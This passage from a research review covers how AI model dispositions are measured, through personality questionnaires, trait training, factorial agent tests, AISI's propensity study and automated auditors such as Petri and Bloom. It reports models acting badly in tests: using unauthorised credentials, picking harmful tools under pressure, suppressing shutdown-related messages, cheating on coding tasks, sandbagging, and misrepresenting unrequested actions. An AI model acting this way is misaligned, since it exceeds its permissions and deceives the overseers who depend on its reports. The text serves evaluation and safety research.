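A questionnaire cannot predict much if its results depend on the order of the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested at least 25 models for this problem in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, using a framework called PERSIST. They asked the models 44 questions about the Big Five personality traits and 27 about the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). They repeated the questions in 250 different orders, and in other experiments they reworded them or asked the models to reason before answering.

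Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. That much variation seems tolerable in a trait score that averages about nine questions, because some of it will cancel out. It is more worrying if a developer relies on a single answer. Models were usually less consistent when they reasoned before answering, apparently because they produced different justifications each time.

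Tosato and colleagues warn that answers far from a model's average, although rare, could correspond to sudden and dangerous changes in behaviour across millions of interactions. Their study cannot test this because it measured only questionnaire answers and did not check whether models misbehave more in conversations where they give unusual ratings.

They also suggest that inconsistency could be a sign of misalignment, since a deceptive model might find it easier to fake a good average than to answer consistently. Their evidence is that models told to play certain undesirable characters gave more variable answers. But one of these characters was a person with schizophrenia, a condition that has nothing to do with misalignment, and a model playing a role on request is not trying to deceive its evaluators.

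Even stable answers would not be enough to predict behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues had models play characters, the models answered related Big Five questions about as consistently as people do, but their scores did not predict their behaviour.

### Advice as a measure of character

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by Google researchers Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), uses dilemmas instead of questionnaires to try to get closer to behaviour. It starts from questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotion regulation, and turns each suitable statement into 16 situational judgement tests. In each test, a user describes a problem and asks which of two actions to take, one that fits the statement or one that goes against it. In one example, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their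 savings or work schedule. All ten people who considered this dilemma would wait, but Grok 4 told the user to book.

The researchers kept the 2,357 of about 2,500 generated dilemmas that all three human reviewers accepted. They put each dilemma to each of 25 models 20 times, and another model sorted the free-text answers by which of the two actions they chose. A model's answers to the same dilemma agreed over 90 per cent of the time, even when people were evenly divided. Most of the variation in a model's advice therefore comes from differences between dilemmas, so repeating a dilemma adds little information.

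The researchers also asked the models how far they agreed with the original statements, reworded as general advice, and compared these ratings with the models' advice in dilemmas where people disagreed. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a rating scale may not correspond to half of a particular set of dilemmas. A better test is whether models that rate themselves as more impulsive also give more impulsive advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-ratings often failed to predict how the models' advice ranked on each trait, even though the dilemmas came from the same statements.

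A model's advice is closer to behaviour than its self-ratings are, but advising someone to spend money hastily is still different from doing it. The study does not test whether a model that gives impulsive advice would also delete files without checking them.

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (July 2026) looked for traits inside a model instead of asking it about them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Big Five trait, they gave an 8-billion-parameter model 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one high in the trait and one low. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the high-conscientiousness reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they reworded the reactions, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature does not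 simply detect particular words.

Raising or lowering these features changed the model's advice in the expected direction across a separate set of situations, and also changed its performance on a test of social skills. Because the researchers changed the features directly, this is better evidence of a common cause than a correlation would be. But the outcomes were again choices and answers in text. The experiment also shows only the effects of changing a feature, and evaluators would need to know whether its natural level predicts how a model behaves.

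### Training that changes many behaviours

The strongest evidence for broad traits in language models comes from training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads to misbehaviour in unrelated areas. One explanation is that models learn many kinds of character from their training text, and that training on insecure code makes a malicious character more likely to appear in any context. Tosato and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found internal features of such characters that predict whether a model will become broadly misaligned. Of all the measures discussed here, these features come closest to a trait score that predicts misbehaviour, but they predict a general change rather than a particular rare act.

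In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to human correction). These conversations made up 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The researchers compared this model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment evaluations and significantly worse on three.

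In a stricter test, the extra conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. One of these used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the researchers used the conversations from the multi-domain experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on ten selected evaluations, so the gains came from rewarding the traits. Some of the study's evaluations score what a model does in a simulated task, such as writing code that cheats or using tools deceptively, so the evidence covers actions as well as statements and advice.

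The researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice. A model without the earlier reinforcement learning became much worse on questions unrelated to medicine, an effect called emergent misalignment. Its score on one general alignment test fell by 0.46, compared with 0.07 for the trait-trained model. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning of any kind might explain some of the trait-trained model's resistance, because the comparison model had received none.

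Very little training can shift a model's answers. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to give the most extreme answers on psychological questionnaires. The smallest training set, for Machiavellianism, had 36 questions. Half the correct answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

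The researchers then tested the models with moral dilemmas and with scenarios in which a lie would bring a larger payoff. In dilemmas where both major moral theories the researchers considered reject the harm, the original models endorsed harmful actions 22.3 per cent of the time, compared with 44.3 per cent for models trained on all three dark traits. The trained models also told an average of 1.44 self-serving lies in three opportunities, compared with 1.03 for the original models. These results come from answers to short scenarios, and no real person lost anything through the lies.

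The training did not produce three clearly separate traits. Models trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic still scored highest on Machiavellianism, as the original models had. This fits a general shift towards a bad character better than a close copy of human personality.

### Broad changes and narrow contexts

These results show that training can change many behaviours at once, but not that a few behaviours can be used to predict how a model will act elsewhere. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured this second point directly and found that the average correlation between two alignment evaluations was only 0.107 across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. That is more than chance would produce, but some of it may come from newer models improving in several unrelated ways at once.

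If single evaluations correlate with each other at 0.107, then under the formulas for averaging human behaviour, an average over 50 of them has a reliability of 0.86 but a correlation of only about 0.30 with one further evaluation. A developer could use such an average to choose the model that behaves better overall, but it would be a weak predictor of how that model would do on a new kind of test.

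Emergent misalignment depends on context. The GPT-4o model, for example, misbehaved mainly when told to format its answers as code. Context also affected the sycophancy results, where a few questionnaire answers earlier in the conversation reversed what several models did. Such models may have a broad trait that still poorly predicts their behaviour in any one conversation.

### From common choices to rare acts

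None of these studies predicts a rare, severe act from a trait score. They measure common choices, and the rate of rare ones may not change with them. Under the threshold model described for people, the rise from 22.3 to 44.3 per cent in the Dark Triad experiment corresponds to a shift of about 0.62 standard deviations. The same shift would make an act that occurs once in 32,000 occasions about 11 times as common. This estimate would be wrong if training created a disposition that appears only with a particular cue. Severe acts could then become far more than 11 times as common in some uses and no more common in others.

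Sheahan and Carroll found a match between everyday faults and Petri's scores, which comes somewhat closer to a test. However, Petri's scores measure how models behave when an auditor provokes them, not how often they commit severe acts in use.

Testing directly whether trait scores predict severe acts would be expensive. If the scores correlated at 0.3 with the rate of a severe act, researchers would need about 85 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the link. If the act occurred about once in 10,000 runs, 100,000 runs per model would produce about ten cases each. The study would then need 8.5 million runs, which would cost $85 million at ten dollars a run. Importance sampling, where it works, might reduce the number of runs but not the number of models. Researchers could produce more models cheaply by training many versions of one, as Lulla and colleagues did with 56 variants. But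 the researchers would have introduced the differences between those versions deliberately, so a trait score that predicted severe acts among them might not do so among models that companies had trained in the ordinary way.

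## How should test situations be chosen?

Trait scores cannot yet replace direct tests, so testers who suspect a disposition have to create situations in which the model might act on it. Voudouris and colleagues argue that these situations are part of what testers measure, because a disposition is a relation between a system and its context. Engineers, for example, measure an object's fragility by finding the force that breaks it. If they reported only that it broke in 3 per cent of an unspecified set of knocks, the figure would depend as much on the knocks as on the object.

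A failure rate on a fixed set of prompts also depends on which prompts were chosen. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, such as whether a piece of chocolate melts or a hand flinches, and concluding from five positive results that the temperature is "62.5 per cent". Hotter tea would score higher, but other indicators would give a different number. Red-teaming can show that a model fails under provocation, but not how close it was to failing beforehand or how sharply its behaviour changes with the incentives.

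Voudouris and colleagues propose that testers first specify the system and suggest which features of the context cause the behaviour. Before running any tests, testers define those features and set a scale for each. They then vary the features and measure how the probability of the behaviour changes, which gives a curve instead of a single rate. The argument is conceptual, and Voudouris and colleagues report no experiment. They also concede that nobody has a mature theory of which features matter for AI systems. A model's context can vary in countless ways, unlike a physical cause such as force, which is a single quantity with a unit.

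### From a suspicion to a test

A developer might suspect that its coding agent acts outside its authorised scope. This suspicion is too vague to test, but the developer can restate it as a prediction that if the authorised way of finishing a task fails and an unauthorised way is available, the agent will take the unauthorised way. This specifies the situation to test and the act to look for, and the prediction would be false if the agent stopped and reported the problem.

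Next, the testers list cues that might activate the disposition, such as a blocked route, a close deadline, the absence of a reviewer, a vaguely worded limit, or a message from another agent recommending a shortcut. They can also draw cues from past incidents. For example, OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack partly to impossible tasks and messages from other agents.

The agent also needs an opportunity and a reason to misbehave. In this test, it has to write a sales report, but its account cannot open one of the tables it needs. A configuration file it must read contains an administrator's password, which it has no permission to use. The password is the opportunity and the unfinished report is the reason. If either were missing, good behaviour would reveal little, as trait activation theory suggests for people.

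The instructions should not determine the outcome. An agent told to finish the report at any cost may use the password out of obedience. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models system prompts that pushed them to different degrees towards or away from tendencies such as risk-taking. For most combinations of model and tendency, the strength of the prompt correlated with the measured tendency at 0.9 or higher. A test with such a prompt mainly measures how well the model follows it. A better prompt describes the agent's job and its ordinary limits, and leaves the agent to apply them.

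Finally, each situation needs matched controls that differ from it in one respect. In one control, the agent's own account can open the table. If the agent uses the administrator's password just as often here, the blocked route is not the cause. In another, the user has given permission to use the password. An agent that uses it equally often with and without permission either is ignoring the limit or has not understood it. Asking the agent in a separate conversation what the limit allows can help show which.

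Some of these steps rest on evidence about language models, and others draw more on research into people.

| Step | Evidence about models | Inferred from psychology |
|---|---|---|
| State an if-then claim | Some retrained models misbehaved mainly when a cue was present | Children had moderately stable if-then patterns |
| List the cues | Impossible tasks preceded the Hugging Face attack | Hurry and lack of supervision affect people |
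| Give an opportunity and a reason | Sol often attacked a forbidden target when its assigned task was very hard | People need an occasion to express a trait |
| Avoid dictating the answer | Measured tendencies closely followed the prompt | Strong situations hide differences between people |
| Include matched controls | Changing only a question's format changed the failure rate | None (ordinary experimental practice) |

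### Raising the pressure in steps

Testers can look for the point at which an agent misbehaves by strengthening one cue in steps. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful one in 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading or preserving itself). They told the agents that both tools would complete the task but warned against the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. After a round without pressure, the agent received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. In one of the six kinds of pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months away to less than an hour.

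Before any pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in about 2.2 per cent of scenarios. Over the full sequence, the tested models used it in 46.9 per cent of scenarios on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0 per cent. On average, the models described the harmful tools as unsafe more than 99 per cent of the time, so ignorance of the danger does not explain these results.

These figures may overstate the effect of pressure, because an agent has 13 rounds in which to misbehave in the full sequence and only one in the baseline. An agent with a 2.2 per cent chance of misbehaving in each round, whatever the pressure, would misbehave at least once in 25 per cent of full sequences. The agent also remembers the earlier rounds, so a failure at the sixth message might result from repeated errors instead of that message's urgency. The senders become more senior as the pressure rises, so the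 effects of urgency and authority are hard to separate.

Testers can separate these effects by starting a new run at each pressure level and adding a control in which the agent receives 12 neutral reminders. They should report the misbehaviour rate at every level rather than only the average. An agent that misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs at each of five levels has the same average as one that misbehaves in 10 per cent at the highest level and never at the others. The first would misbehave in ordinary use, but the second might do so only when a customer put it under extreme pressure.

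The steps between pressure messages may also be less even than they look. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* used a model to write more than 8,000 multiple-choice items, each meant to separate two neighbouring levels of a tendency on a seven-point scale. A second model, which did not see the intended ranges, judged the range of levels at which the preferred answer would be right. It matched the intended range exactly for 30.5 per cent of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. Independent raters should therefore rank pressure messages before testers treat them as a scale.

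Voudouris and colleagues hope that testers can measure a disposition at safe levels of pressure and extend the curve to levels too dangerous to test, as engineers estimate a material's strength without destroying it. This depends on pressure acting like a physical load, which Littlewood and Strigini doubted for software. Changes unrelated to pressure can also have a large effect. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings unchanged, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. A curve measured with one set of names could therefore be badly wrong for another.

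### Thirty-two situations

Several cues may matter at once, and a factorial design tests them together by using every combination. The test of the coding agent could have five factors with two levels each.

| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Opens the table | Cannot open the table |
| Deadline | Next week | In an hour |
| Review | A person will read the log | Nobody will read the log |
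| Limit on access | Stated explicitly | Implied by the job description |
| Other agents | No message | A message recommends using the password |

Combining five factors with two levels each gives 2⁵, or 32, situations, and 50 runs of each make 1,600. Each factor is at its first level in half of the runs and at its second in the other half, so the testers can use all 1,600 runs to estimate every factor's effect. Suppose blocking the agent's account raises the average rate of unauthorised access from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The testers should expect about 0.8 cases in the 800 runs where the account works and 16 in the 800 where it doesn't. They would have about a 98 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

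Changing one factor at a time would be less efficient. The testers would need about 267 runs each of a baseline and five variants. They would be comparing an expected 0.3 cases with 5.3, and would have less than a 40 per cent chance of detecting the same effect.

Averages can mislead if the agent misbehaves only when several cues occur together. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs when all five factors are at their second level, and never otherwise. The 50 runs of that situation should produce about five cases. Every factor would then appear to raise the average rate from zero to about 0.6 per cent, although none has any effect alone. The testers therefore need to look at the 32 separate rates as well. But if the rate in the critical situation were only 1 per cent, they would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no cases in its 50 runs.

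### AISI's test of 12 factors

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) applied this approach on a much larger scale at AISI, with 23 models, 11 simulated work environments and 628,653 runs. In one environment, an assistant chooses which messages a chief executive sees and could suppress a message recommending that the assistant be discontinued. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about AI. The researchers call such acts "unsanctioned" because they may have causes other than misaligned values.

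They varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system that pursues goals and considers consequences:

- a stated goal
- a conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals
- a threat to the AI, such as replacement
- human review of its actions
- whether the unsanctioned act would work
- whether its reasoning was private

The other six were instructions about avoiding misaligned acts, acting independently and how to reason, along with the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label for the model's reasoning. Some factors had up to eight values. A full set would have about 7.4 million combinations, so the researchers drew each factor's value at random for every run. They then fitted a logistic regression:

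P(unsanctioned act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b is the baseline for a particular model in a particular environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of factor i at its current value. Each effect multiplies the odds, which are the chance that the act happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In odds, a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much larger relative change than one from 50 to 54 per cent. Blocking the account in the coding example multiplies the odds by about 20. The researchers used a Bayesian version of the regression, which starts with weak assumptions about each effect and uses the data to estimate a range of plausible values.

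Stated goals, goal conflicts, and instructions about misalignment and independence had the largest effects. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regression explained, and for between 30 and 70 per cent in most of the 17 models with enough data. This share showed no clear trend with capability. Whether an act would work made little difference, which is some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models' behaviour. However, the cues about whether it would work were often subtler than those about threats or goal conflicts. Human review also had weak and inconsistent effects, so testers shouldn't assume that models behave better when supervised.

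More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this result came from one environment. In it, a user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending it, which may have been reasonable. When the researchers excluded this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

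One of the excluded environments shows how hard it is to rule out honest mistakes. Models had to review transcripts of other AI runs for cheating and decide whether deployment should continue. In 7,107 of 7,118 runs, Llama 3.3 70B took the unsanctioned action of recommending deployment despite the cheating. But the researchers found that many models had often failed to read all the transcripts, so these recommendations are weak evidence that the models meant to hide anything.

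The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned acts, and the researchers had to revise them until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular analysis. Suppose that testers try 20 wordings of a threat, running each 100 times, and the model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time with every wording. There is an 81 per cent chance that at least one wording will produce three or more cases. If the testers keep that wording and compare it with a control without the threat, the model will probably misbehave less often in the control, even if the threat has no effect. They can avoid this error by discarding the runs they used to choose the wording and testing it again alongside the control.

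Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk by testing their revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They still favoured conditions they expected to cause trouble, such as goal conflicts, which they included in 75 per cent of runs, but they do not consider this a major limitation. They are more concerned about whether the results apply elsewhere, because they designed the environments to produce unsanctioned acts and some models noticed they were being tested. The 11 environments are also variations on only six basic scenarios. Apart from a small exploratory test, the researchers did not study how factors interact, because they expected these effects to be smaller and harder to measure. That may be reasonable for common behaviour, but a rare act may depend on an unusual combination of factors.

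### How often does each situation occur?

In the test of the coding agent, each situation makes up one thirty-second of the runs, but its share of the agent's real work may be very different. To estimate the overall failure rate in use, testers multiply each situation's failure rate by its share of real work and add the results. A situation that occurs in one of every 100,000 cases and has a 10 per cent failure rate contributes one failure per million cases.

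The factorial design is good at finding causes but poor at estimating this total. Suppose that the agent's account is blocked in one real task per 1,000 and that the average rates from the test also hold in use. Blocked tasks then contribute about two failures per 100,000 tasks, while the others contribute about 100. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the 0.1 per cent failure rate in unblocked tasks. Testers would probably see at most one such failure in 800 runs, so they would have little data for estimating that rate. Replaying ordinary tasks would measure it better.

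The frequency of a rare critical situation is usually harder to measure than the failure rate within it. Suppose testers run such a situation 1,000 times and see 100 failures, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 8.2 to 12.0 per cent for the failure rate. They then search 200,000 past tasks and find the situation twice. Its estimated frequency is one per 100,000 tasks, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 per 100,000. The table shows how many failures per million tasks the situation would contribute.

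| Failure rate in the situation | Lowest plausible frequency | Observed frequency | Highest plausible frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 10.0% | 0.12 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 12.0% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Uncertainty about the failure rate changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, while uncertainty about how often the situation occurs changes it by a factor of 30. Running the staged situation a million more times would not reduce the larger uncertainty. Searching more past tasks would, but only if the search recognises the situation reliably. If it wrongly flagged one task in 10,000, it would add about 20 false cases to the two real ones.

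The weights also have to reflect how often cues occur together. If accounts are blocked in one task per 100, one task per 1,000 goes unreviewed, and the two conditions are independent, they occur together in one task per 100,000. But if unreviewed tasks run at night, when accounts are always blocked, they occur together in one task per 1,000, which is 100 times as often. Developers should therefore publish the failure rate for each situation as well as the weighted total, so that customers can apply weights that fit their own use.

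### Predicting a new situation

Testers can check whether they have identified the right cues by predicting what the model will do in new situations. Trying a new combination of the same five factors is an easy check, because the task and most of the wording stay the same. A harder check is to apply the if-then claim in a different setting, such as one where a hospital scheduling agent cannot open a staff rota and finds a colleague's login details. If the testers predict a failure rate of 2 per cent, they should expect about eight failures in 400 runs, though anything from 3 to 14 would be consistent with the prediction. The prediction should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming the average rate from the earlier situations.

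AISI's regression cannot predict the failure rate in a new environment without a baseline b for that combination of model and environment, and these baselines can differ greatly. GPT-5 committed no unsanctioned acts in 5,309 runs across ten of the environments, but committed them in 30 per cent of 2,248 runs in the eleventh, where it had to flag an incorrect automated decision. A forecast based on the first ten would have been close to zero, though confusion may explain some of the cases in the eleventh. If testers set the baseline with some trial runs in the new environment, they could at least check whether each factor has the predicted effect.

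Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have tested prediction on held-out tasks, though they did not try to predict misbehaviour. They trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly in six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. One version used only ratings of the abilities each question requires. A second version added ratings of how far the question involves risk aversion, extraversion and a readiness to answer without enough knowledge. They trained each version on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, holding out each benchmark in turn.

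Accuracy here is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Across 12 models, the extra ratings raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points on held-out benchmarks (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the models. When the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.15 points and could easily have been chance. The ratings helped most with unfamiliar tasks, but the improvement was small, and the classifier was predicting correct answers rather than misaligned behaviour.

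A similar check for a very rare act would take many runs, so checking the claim in new situations where it predicts that the act will be common would take fewer.

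## How do automated auditors search for unforeseen failures?

An automated auditor is a model that writes scenarios, converses with the model under test (the target) and looks for misbehaviour. Testers who design situations by hand look only for faults that someone already suspects, but an auditor can try many scenarios quickly and change its approach when the target does something unexpected. Anthropic's staff spent more than an afternoon building a test of how far models rely on their written reasoning, then rebuilt it in about 15 minutes with an automated auditor.

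Automated searches for failures predate these auditors. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for catastrophic failures in simulated driving and humanoid control. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to guide a search, so they learned where to look from weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly recommends trying new scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. Testing on older models helps only if the new model's failures resemble theirs.

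### Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the company's open-source auditor, which works in these steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph that describes a scenario and what to look for. In one seed, an AI adviser at a wealth management firm finds a file showing that from tomorrow it will have to favour risky investments.
2. The auditor fills in the details, writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the target uses.
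3. If the target refuses or the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
5. Researchers read the most interesting transcripts and revise the seeds.

The third and fifth steps direct the search towards promising cases. When a model refused, early versions of the auditor asked again or applied more pressure. This usually led to more refusals, so Anthropic instructed the auditor to go back sooner. Going back makes failures easier to find, but it also makes their frequency harder to estimate. If each approach has a 5 per cent chance of producing misbehaviour, an auditor that tries ten independent approaches has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

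The judge's list includes broad dimensions such as "needs attention", so the judge can flag behaviour that the seed did not mention. But Petri still depends on people for its starting points. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying scenarios that people had written.

In its first large trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did about equally well and had the best results on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic considered concerning.

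The trial also produced cases of whistleblowing, in which a model reported apparent wrongdoing by its organisation without being asked. Some of these reports made little sense, such as attempts to expose a company for putting sugar in sweets, or for dumping clean water into the ocean when the documents explicitly described this as safe. The auditor found these cases, but researchers had to suggest and test explanations themselves. They read transcripts from one model, listed four possible causes and varied each in controlled tests. Models reported more often when they were acting independently, when the organisation's leaders were involved and when the wrongdoing was real. Suspicious-sounding remarks, such as a warning that a regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect on only two models.

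Anthropic added 70 seeds for the second version, released in January 2026, bringing the total to 181. It ran each seed with two auditors, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 showed a pattern of taking major actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic released the third version of Petri in May 2026 and transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Researchers can now modify the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software, which should make the tests more realistic. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 seeds, 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit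 of 30 turns per conversation. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

Petri's scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a model misbehaves. Suppose 10 of 111 seeds give a model a reason to resist being shut down, and it resists in all ten, or 9 per cent of audits. Adding 70 seeds on other subjects would lower the figure to 5.5 per cent without any change in the model. Anthropic accepts that the mix of seeds is largely arbitrary.

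The choice of auditor and judge also affects the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the target about 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores than other judges did. Even when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.

### Bloom

Once Petri has found a behaviour, testers may want to know how readily a model shows it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to measure this. The researcher provides a description of one behaviour, with example transcripts if they have any. One model analyses the description and writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out. Another plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that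 score at least 7. This rate averages over many scenarios, unlike the elicitation probability of a single input.

In the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the scenario writer produces seeds and a scoring guide that Petri's auditor and judge use. *Petri Bloom* includes more than 20 ready-made behaviours, such as self-preservation and leaking data.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. One behaviour was self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work when it should judge neutrally. In a smaller study of four Claude models, Bloom ranked them in the same order as Anthropic's earlier test, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. It also showed that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when it reasoned for longer, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge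 its own entry.

The absolute rates depended heavily on the setup. Giving Bloom one example of self-preference raised them, because without one it used a different kind of scenario. The models' ranking also changed with how much the auditor reasoned, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

A hundred conversations can reveal a rare disposition only if the scenarios often elicit the behaviour. If none of the 100 shows it, the behaviour could still occur in up to 3 per cent of further scenarios from the same generator, by the rule of three. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some consistently produced the behaviour, others consistently did not, and those with middling average scores varied from run to run. Testers therefore usually learn more from new scenarios than from repeats, unless they are looking for a failure that occurs at random.

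### Investigator agents

Petri's auditor follows written instructions and does not learn from one audit to the next unless someone revises them. Researchers can instead train a model to search. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start with a behaviour and look for prompts that would cause it. If o is an output that shows the behaviour and x is a prompt, Bayes' rule gives

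P(x | o) ∝ P(o | x) × P(x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the target gives this output to the prompt, and the second is the probability of the prompt itself. A prompt therefore scores well only if it is both effective and plausible. Li and colleagues train investigator models to imitate this distribution, so they can propose prompts for a new behaviour without starting the search again.

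Training an investigator model to find very rare behaviour is difficult because the model learns from successful attempts. If the target misbehaves once in a million answers, almost every attempt gets no reward, so the rewards don't show which prompts are slightly better than others. In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this with a method it calls the propensity bound, or PRBO. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from the lab explained that PRBO samples from a separate proposal model to obtain a smoother reward, which is also a mathematical lower bound.

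A bound of this kind follows from the formula for importance sampling. As before, P(o) and A(o) are the probabilities of output o under the target and the proposal model. Let s(o) be a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how strongly o shows the behaviour. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a result called Jensen's inequality, so

log E_P[s(o)] ≥ E_A[log s(o) + log P(o) − log A(o)]

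E_P is the average over the target's outputs, and E_A is the average over the proposal's. If s(o) is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, the left side is the logarithm of the elicitation probability. The proposal must then produce only misbehaviour, because any other output has s(o) = 0, and log 0 would make the bound useless.

The imagined bookkeeping model, which deletes a log entry with probability 0.00005 and overwrites it with the same probability, shows how the bound works. Suppose the proposal always deletes the entry, in the same ways and proportions as the original model. The bound is then 0.00005. Importance sampling with this proposal would give the same number as an estimate, which would be half the true probability. As a lower bound, 0.00005 is correct. Missing a route to the behaviour can only lower the bound, although an average over a small sample can still come out too high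 by chance.

The bound can also show an investigator which prompts are more likely to produce the behaviour, even when it is too rare to appear in ordinary sampling. Suppose that one prompt produces the behaviour once in a billion answers and another once in a million. A thousand ordinary answers to each would almost certainly contain no examples of it. If the bound is equally tight for both prompts, its natural logarithm is 6.9 higher for the second, so the investigator learns to write more prompts like that one.

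*3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's page introducing employers to job-seekers, reports that the lab Transluce trained investigators to write realistic prompts that elicit specified behaviours from open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5. Realistic prompts matter because a nonsense string that triggers misbehaviour would reveal little about ordinary use. The investigators target open models because the formula requires the probability of each output under the target. In preliminary work, Transluce also varied features of the successful prompts to see which affected the behaviour.

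A lower bound on a model's failure rate for one kind of prompt does not give a useful estimate of its failure rate in deployment. If the model fails on at least 2 per cent of such prompts, and they make up at least one in a million real prompts, the deployment rate is at least 2 in 100 million. The true rate could be far higher, because the model may also fail on prompts that the investigator never wrote.

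### Finding planted faults

Researchers can test an auditor by planting a fault and checking whether the auditor finds it. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models hidden instructions to adopt one of ten quirks, such as flattering the user, growing more enthusiastic over the conversation, or deliberately doing poor work on AI research. Using 50 conversations per quirk, the auditor Bloom clearly distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. It did not for the tenth, self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

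Bloom received a description of each quirk in advance, so the result shows that it can measure a behaviour, but not that it can discover one. The quirks were also fairly easy to bring out because the instruction was present in every conversation. Even so, the choice of auditor mattered. On the enthusiasm quirk, most auditors found a gap of about six points between the two models, while GPT-5 found a gap of only one point.

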